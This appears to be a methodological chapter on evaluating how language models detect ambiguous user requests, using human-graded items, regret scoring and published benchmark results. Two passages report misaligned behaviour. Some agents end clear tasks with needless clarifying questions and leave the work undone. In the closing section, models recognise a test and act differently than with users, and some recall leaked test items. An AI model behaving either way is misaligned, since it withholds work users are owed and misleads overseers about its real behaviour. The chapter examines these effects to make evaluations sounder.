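### The population and language the grades apply to

A grade describes how a particular group reads particular words. *Pretesting Methods in Cross-Cultural Research* (Aizpurua, 2020) gives examples of careful translations that people in different countries understood differently. In five of six countries, people took "friends and acquaintances" to include family, but in Thailand they took it to exclude relatives. Americans asked about pride in the Social Security system mostly thought of pensions, while most people in Spain thought of health care.

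People who share a language can still misunderstand different phrases. In tests of the Spanish version of the 2020 US census form, only people who spoke no English misunderstood the phrase for "live or stay somewhere else", but bilingual people misunderstood the phrase for "housemate or roommate" more often than those who spoke no English. An evaluator who recruits only bilingual participants because they are easier to interview may therefore give some items the wrong grade.

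Mixing populations can also create ambiguity that neither population has on its own. If everyone in one country held one reading and everyone in another held a different one, each group would have a reading divergence of 0, but an equal mixture would have 0.50. The right grade is 0.50 if the model has no information about where the user lives; otherwise, the evaluator should grade each group separately.

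Pretesting methods may not transfer to other populations. Aizpurua reports that women with little schooling in Ethiopia and Kenya found it difficult to paraphrase questions or think aloud. The consistency of people's answers can also vary between countries. *Developing a Survey Tool to Assess Implementation of Evidence-Based Chronic Disease Prevention* describes a survey that 165 health workers in four countries took twice. By one measure, all seven questions with ordered answers were at least moderately reliable in the United States and six were in Australia, but only three were in Brazil and three in China. Some of this difference may be due to the measure, which is low when people all give similar answers. On one question, Brazilians repeated their answers more often than Australians (67 percent against 56 percent), but the reliability score for Brazil was almost zero.

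The answer key should therefore come with a statement like this one, written for the invented set:

These grades apply to adults in the United Kingdom who use English at work and keep an electronic calendar. Two groups of 800 volunteers from an online panel gave their readings of the requests in March 2026. They saw each request in English, with its date and file. Nobody has tested the grades on shift workers, in other countries or in translation.

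To extend the set to another English-speaking country, the evaluator can have 100 people there respond to each of 20 randomly chosen versions and compare their readings with the original ones. The evaluator needs to compare the share of people who had each reading as well as the grades, because a 70/30 split and a 30/70 split have the same reading divergence but different most common readings. If more than three of the 20 versions differ from the original results by more than chance would explain, the whole set needs new grades. A translated set always needs new grades and new interviews, because its words may have readings that the English words lack.

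## Scoring models on graded items

People have graded the 80 versions in the example set, so the evaluator can now test models on them. The result depends heavily on what the evaluator asks a model to do. A model might call the Thursday version of the calendar item ambiguous when asked whether it is, list only one reading when asked for its readings, and answer "three" without comment when a user types the question.

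### Four ways to elicit detection

| Format | Example for the calendar item | What it measures | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Is this question ambiguous? Answer yes or no." | Whether the model calls the item ambiguous | A habit of saying yes or no |
| List of readings | "List each period the user might mean. There may be only one." | Whether the model can produce the readings people hold | How long a list the model tends to write |
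| Unprompted clarifying question | The user's question alone | Whether the model asks before it answers | Its policy on interrupting users |
| Signals inside the model | Internal activity or answer probabilities as it reads the item | Whether the model's processing differs between ambiguous and clear items | Other differences between those items |

Asking a model directly whether an item is ambiguous can prompt a "yes", because people rarely ask that unless they suspect it is. The question also encourages the model to look for unlikely second readings.

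In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) changed words in 40 ambiguous sentences to make a set of 1,529, of which 671 were still ambiguous. They tested four small open models on each sentence, using eight prompts. One model, Gemma, labeled nearly every sentence ambiguous, so its accuracy mostly reflected the share of ambiguous sentences in each set. It scored 53 percent on the set for grammatical ambiguity, where about half the sentences were ambiguous, and 27 and 25 percent on the sets for word meaning and sound, where about 27 percent were.

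Mo, Lu and colleagues found similar response patterns in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (May 2026). Their dataset, CHA-Gen, has 5,712 Chinese sentences, and answering "no" every time when asked whether a sentence is ambiguous would be right 58 percent of the time. Only two of 12 models beat that, and the best was right 63 percent of the time. Asking which of two sentences was more ambiguous didn't help much, because many models tended to choose the first or the second regardless of content. Their answers were usually more balanced when they reasoned first.

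These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. An evaluator should still compare any score with that of a model that gives every item the same answer. A simple check is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for a model that always answers yes or always answers no.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how likely a second reading must be before the model calls a phrase ambiguous. One phrase in CHA-Gen can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery". Qwen3-32B described both readings, then answered "no" because the first was more likely. Mo and colleagues count this as an error, but "no" would be reasonable if 98 percent of people read the phrase the first way.

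### Lists and clarifying questions

A model can guess that a sentence is ambiguous more easily than it can list the readings. In *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had eight models explain ambiguous Chinese sentences. The models gave between 27 and 40 percent of the meanings that annotators had listed, and telling them that a sentence was ambiguous changed this by about 2 percentage points at most. No model gave a complete list for any sentence. This result is so uniform that the scoring may be partly responsible, since another language model decided which meanings matched. For the calendar item, the evaluator can avoid this problem by using dates to match readings.

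Of the four, an unprompted clarifying question is the closest to ordinary use. *When Search Agents Should Ask*, a benchmark from June 2026, counts a question as a hit only if it targets the ambiguity. By that rule, "Would you like the names of the meetings too?" would not count for the calendar item.

A model that doesn't ask for clarification may still have noticed the ambiguity. Its developer may have trained it to answer first and let the user correct it, or it may be working in the background with nobody to ask. The GPT-5.4 agent that received incomplete research requests asked for clarification in at most 18 percent of runs, which could reflect either poor detection or a tendency not to interrupt.

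Models also differ in how often they ask needless questions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) tested 11 models as agents that use software tools. On 156 clear tasks, Gemini 3 Flash asked a needless question 2.6 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.3 percent. These figures count only runs in which the agent changed nothing, failed the task and ended with a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 18.6 percent of the clear tasks overall, so nearly all its failures were of this kind. Flash is the smaller, cheaper model, so the gap probably has more to do with the models' policies on when to ask than with their ability.

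To tell whether a model misses an ambiguity or detects it without asking, the evaluator can present the same items in several formats. If the model lists both periods that "last week" could mean but never asks which one the user intends, it has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it to ask. The evaluator can also add an instruction such as "Ask if you are unsure what the user means." If the model then asks more often about ambiguous items but not about controls, it was probably detecting the ambiguity before without asking. If it asks more often about both, the instruction has only made it more likely to ask questions in general.

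Some models answer and state the reading they used, as in "Three, counting Monday 2 to Sunday 8 March." The evaluator should record this separately from asking for clarification and from guessing silently, because the user can easily spot a wrong reading. It doesn't prove that the model detected the ambiguity, since a model might state the dates on every item.

### Signals inside a model

A model's internal activity may distinguish ambiguous items even when its answers don't. Karamolegkou and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the numbers a model computes as it reads, on two of their models. They used 142 variants of "The man saw the woman with the telescope". Either person may have the telescope, but replacing "telescope" with "book" leaves only one sensible reading. Probes that used the models' activity at the last noun were right at least 90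 percent of the time, far more often than the models' own answers.

This is weaker evidence of detection than it sounds, because the probes were trained and tested on variants of the same sentence and could have succeeded by separating optical instruments from other objects. Probes at the first noun and verb were also right 60 to 70 percent of the time, before the models had reached the last noun, so the variants may have differed in other ways or one label may have been more common. An evaluator should train a probe on some item families and test it on others. Even then, a successful probe would show only that the information is available. Training one also requires access to the model's internals.

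The probability that a model assigns to "yes" is easier to obtain. But in one test by Wu, Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's probability of calling a sentence ambiguous did not consistently fall after they reworded the sentence to remove the ambiguity.

Variation among repeated outputs is another indirect signal, and measuring it doesn't require access to a model's internals. Mo and colleagues had models translate each sentence into English 50 times, grouped the translations by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. Ambiguous sentences had higher average entropy than clear ones for every model. The gap was much smaller in models with instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

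| Qwen2.5-7B on CHA-Gen, May 2026 | Ambiguous sentences | Clear sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 1.61 | 1.31 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.44 | 0.38 |

One phrase can be translated as "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". The untuned model gave the first translation 42 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, while the tuned model always gave the second. The tuned model might still recognise the first reading if asked, so its consistent translations show which reading it prefers rather than whether it can detect the ambiguity.

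Translation would also work badly for the calendar item, because a translator can often keep "last week" ambiguous in another language. Mo and colleagues saw this with pronouns, which gave one of the weakest signals. An evaluator could instead have the model answer the question 50 times and state the dates it used each time.

### Equal accuracy, different curves

Suppose 20 of the 80 versions are control items and the other 60 are split evenly among three bands of reading divergence. Two hypothetical models classify each item as ambiguous or unambiguous.

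| Reading divergence | Items | Model A reports ambiguity | Model B reports ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 20 | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
| Below 0.30 | 20 | 6 (30%) | 13 (65%) |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| Above 0.60 | 20 | 20 (100%) | 13 (65%) |
| **Accuracy** | 80 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| **Rank correlation with the grade** | 80 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Both models raise two false alarms and detect 40 of the 60 ambiguous items. They therefore have the same accuracy and the same F1 score, a common measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But Model A's detection rate rises with the grade, so it mostly misses items that few people read differently. Model B's detection rate is flat. It misses seven of the 20 items on which people disagree most, and it may be reacting to something other than ambiguity, such as a phrase that appears in all three bands.

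The rank correlation between the human grades and the model's responses summarises the difference in one number. Items in the same band count as tied in the table. A model that gives a single yes-or-no verdict per item would reach only 0.89 even if it flagged exactly the two most ambiguous bands, because so many items tie.

The evaluator can get a finer score by running each item 20 times and using the share of "yes" answers. The evaluator can also ask the model, "Out of 100 people who typed this, how many would mean each period?" and calculate reading divergence from the reply. This resembles using simulated respondents, who tend to be too similar, so the evaluator should check the size of the predicted grades as well as their order. A model that predicted 0.02 for the Monday version and 0.05 for the Thursday version would order them correctly but get both grades badly wrong.

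Twenty controls are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Two false alarms out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 1 to 32 percent. With 200 controls and the same 10 percent rate, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. Versions in the same family also resemble one another, so the evaluator should calculate margins of error by resampling whole families rather than single items.

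When a model lists readings, its recall is the proportion of readings in the key that it includes. Weighting each reading by its share gives more credit for common readings. The table shows scores for three possible lists for the Thursday version, whose readings have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Readings the model lists | Plain recall | Recall weighted by share | Share of the other 40% covered |
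|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Sunday | 33% | 60% | 0% |
| Monday to Sunday, Monday to Friday | 67% | 70% | 25% |
| Monday to Sunday, past seven days | 67% | 90% | 75% |

Plain recall gives the last two lists the same score, although the third covers readings held by many more people. Weighted recall separates them but gives 60 percent to a model that detected no ambiguity. The last column corrects this by leaving out the most common reading. A model could still score well by listing every period it can generate, so the evaluator should also report how many of the listed readings nobody holds. On a control item, any second reading counts as a false alarm.

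### What needless questions cost

For clarifying questions, the evaluator can score the consequences of what the model does. *One More Turn, Less Regret*, a benchmark from July 2026, is based on regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available. The table gives the expected regret of asking and of acting on the most common reading, using the earlier penalties of 1 unit for a clarifying question, 2 for a wrong count and 100 for wrongly deleting a series of meetings.

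| Request | Regret if the model asks | Regret if it acts on the most common reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dated calendar question | 1.0 | 0 |
| Calendar question on Thursday | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Delete Ana's weekly meeting" | 0 | 4.0 |

The last two rows compare the loss from asking (1) with the expected losses calculated earlier for answering "three" (0.6) and deleting the series (5).

Over these three requests, a model that always asks has an average regret of 0.47, compared with 1.33 for one that never asks. But a much larger share of real users' requests is probably clear. In a set of 98 dated questions, one Thursday question and one deletion, the averages would be 0.98 for always asking and 0.04 for never asking. The evaluator should therefore weight the requests by how often they occur in use, and report serious errors separately so that the average doesn't hide them.

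Asking also helps only if the model asks well and uses the reply. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models answered ambiguous questions while talking to a simulated user. On questions from AmbigQA, asking for clarification reduced the average number of wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28, but it lengthened conversations from 1.9 to 4.2 turns and lowered accuracy from 63 to 60 percent. Many of the clarifying questions were repetitive or irrelevant. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for measuring whether a model detects ambiguity or asks a plausible question, but not how it uses the answer or when it stops asking. For the calendar item, the evaluator can reply "the past seven days" and check that the model then answers "four".

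### The human ceiling

No model can match the human grades perfectly, because the grades contain chance variation. To estimate the highest score a model could reach, the evaluator randomly splits the 100 people who read each version into two groups of 50, calculates every version's grade in each group, and correlates the two sets of grades. The evaluator repeats this with many random splits and averages the correlations to get the split-half correlation.

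Suppose it is 0.80. That is the reliability of a grade from 50 people, and a grade from 100 people is more reliable. The usual correction, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives

2 × 0.80 / (1 + 0.80) = 0.89.

A model that predicted the true grades exactly would correlate with the measured grades at about √0.89 = 0.94, so a model that scores 0.75 has reached about 80 percent of the ceiling. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations. The evaluator should also repeat the calculation without the controls, because a model can get a high correlation just by separating clear items from ambiguous ones.

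Some published ceilings use a different method. In *AmbiStory*, Gehring and Roth (2025) collected ratings for short stories that contain a word with two meanings. In one story, a woman feels overwhelmed and "took three shots that day". At least five people rated how plausible it was that "shots" meant small drinks of liquor, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (the only plausible meaning). They all chose 3. The dataset has 3,798 such story-meaning pairs. SemEval, a series of competitions for language software, used it for Task 5 in January 2026.

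The competition scored each system on the rank correlation (ρ) between its ratings and people's average ratings, and on accuracy, the share of its ratings that were correct. A rating was correct if it was within one standard deviation of the average, or within 1 point if the standard deviation was less than 1. Accuracy is a lenient metric where people disagree. If five people choose 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, then 2, 3 and 4 all count as correct.

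*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Wu, Markchom and Liang, 2026) describes the ninth-place entry, which used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Islam and Erana, 2026) describes the fourth-place entry, which averaged ratings from six models and three prompts. All scores below are for the same 930 test samples.

| System | Date | ρ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating 4 for every sample | November 2025 | None | 56% |
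| GPT-4o without examples (Gehring and Roth) | November 2025 | 0.76 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with four examples (Gehring and Roth) | November 2025 | 0.77 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, ninth place | January 2026 | 0.73 | 79% |
| Average of six models, fourth place | January 2026 | 0.83 | 88% |
| Team SRCB, first place | January 2026 | 0.86 | 93% |
| Human "upper bound" (Gehring and Roth) | November 2025 | 0.83 | 89% |

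A third team got similar results with GPT-4o. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.76 for the model on the test set.

The winning system beat the human upper bound, which is an average of individual annotators' scores rather than a limit on what a system can score. Gehring and Roth compared each annotator with the others in the same group and averaged the best score from each group. The result is higher than a typical person would score, but a system that predicts the average can still beat it because each of the scores reflects only one person's judgments.

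Both can be roughly estimated from their agreement statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and was 0.506. If one person's rating has about that reliability, the average of five has a reliability of 5 × 0.506 / (1 + 4 × 0.506) = 0.84, and the ceiling is √0.84 ≈ 0.91. By the same reasoning, a typical annotator would correlate with the average of four others at about 0.64. So GPT-4o, at 0.73, was probably closer to the average view than most individuals were, and the winner was near the ceiling.

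The results suggest that models can predict how plausible people find a given reading. Because the task supplies that reading, the results don't show that a model would notice the ambiguity or identify the reading unprompted.

### Prompts, leaked items and recognised tests

The wording of a prompt can change a score as much as the choice of model. Wu, Markchom and Liang raised GPT-5.2's correlation on the test set from 0.64 to 0.72 by replacing the prompt's five examples with instructions to judge each part of the story separately and follow fixed rules. With the second prompt, the older GPT-4o scored about the same as GPT-5.2. Islam and Erana found that showing both meanings together, instead of one at a time, improved the overall score of nine of ten models on a separate development set.

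Step-by-step reasoning has less consistent effects. It made the answers in CHA-Gen more balanced, but it lowered the overall scores of six of the ten models that Islam and Erana tested. An evaluator should therefore write several prompts in advance, try them out on families that aren't in the test, and report the range of scores. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the test results would favour whichever model had the most attempts.

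Examples in a prompt can also give away clues. DeepSeek-R1 scored 63 out of 100 on the detection test by Wu, Liu and colleagues, and 87 when the prompt included similar sentences with their labels. A small classifier trained on the same dataset was right 95 percent of the time, and sentence length was one of its inputs. The examples may have helped DeepSeek-R1 detect ambiguity, or recognize how the annotators usually wrote the clear versions. The text-only baseline used in validation would help distinguish these two explanations.

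A model may also have seen the items during training. Karamolegkou and colleagues took many of their sentences from textbooks and other public sources. When they replaced a word with a synonym, some models still explained the original sentence, which suggests those models had memorised it. The labels for the SemEval test set became public after the competition, so scores from models trained since then are harder to trust.

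To limit leakage, the evaluator can publish a few families as examples and keep the rest private. The evaluator can also make new copies of an item with different names and dates. For the calendar item, the new request has to fall on the same weekday, and the meetings have to keep their places relative to it, or the grade may no longer apply. If a model does much better on the published families than on equally difficult private ones, it was probably trained on the published ones.

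A model can recognise that it is in a test even when the items have new names and dates. Sixty of the 80 versions are ambiguous, a far higher proportion than in ordinary use, and a model that sees many of them in one conversation may start looking for second readings. It may also ask more questions than it would with a real user because it infers that the test rewards them. The evaluator should give each item in a new conversation, include the kind of files and instructions the assistant normally has, and leave out words such as "ambiguity" and "benchmark".

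The evaluator can compare the model's behaviour on test items with its behaviour on the requests collected from consenting users during validation. Suppose a model asks which period is meant in 60 percent of test items that say "last week", but in only 15 percent of users' requests with the same phrase, on the same weekday and with similar calendars. Its test score would be a poor guide to what users will experience, whether or not the difference arises because the model recognises the test.
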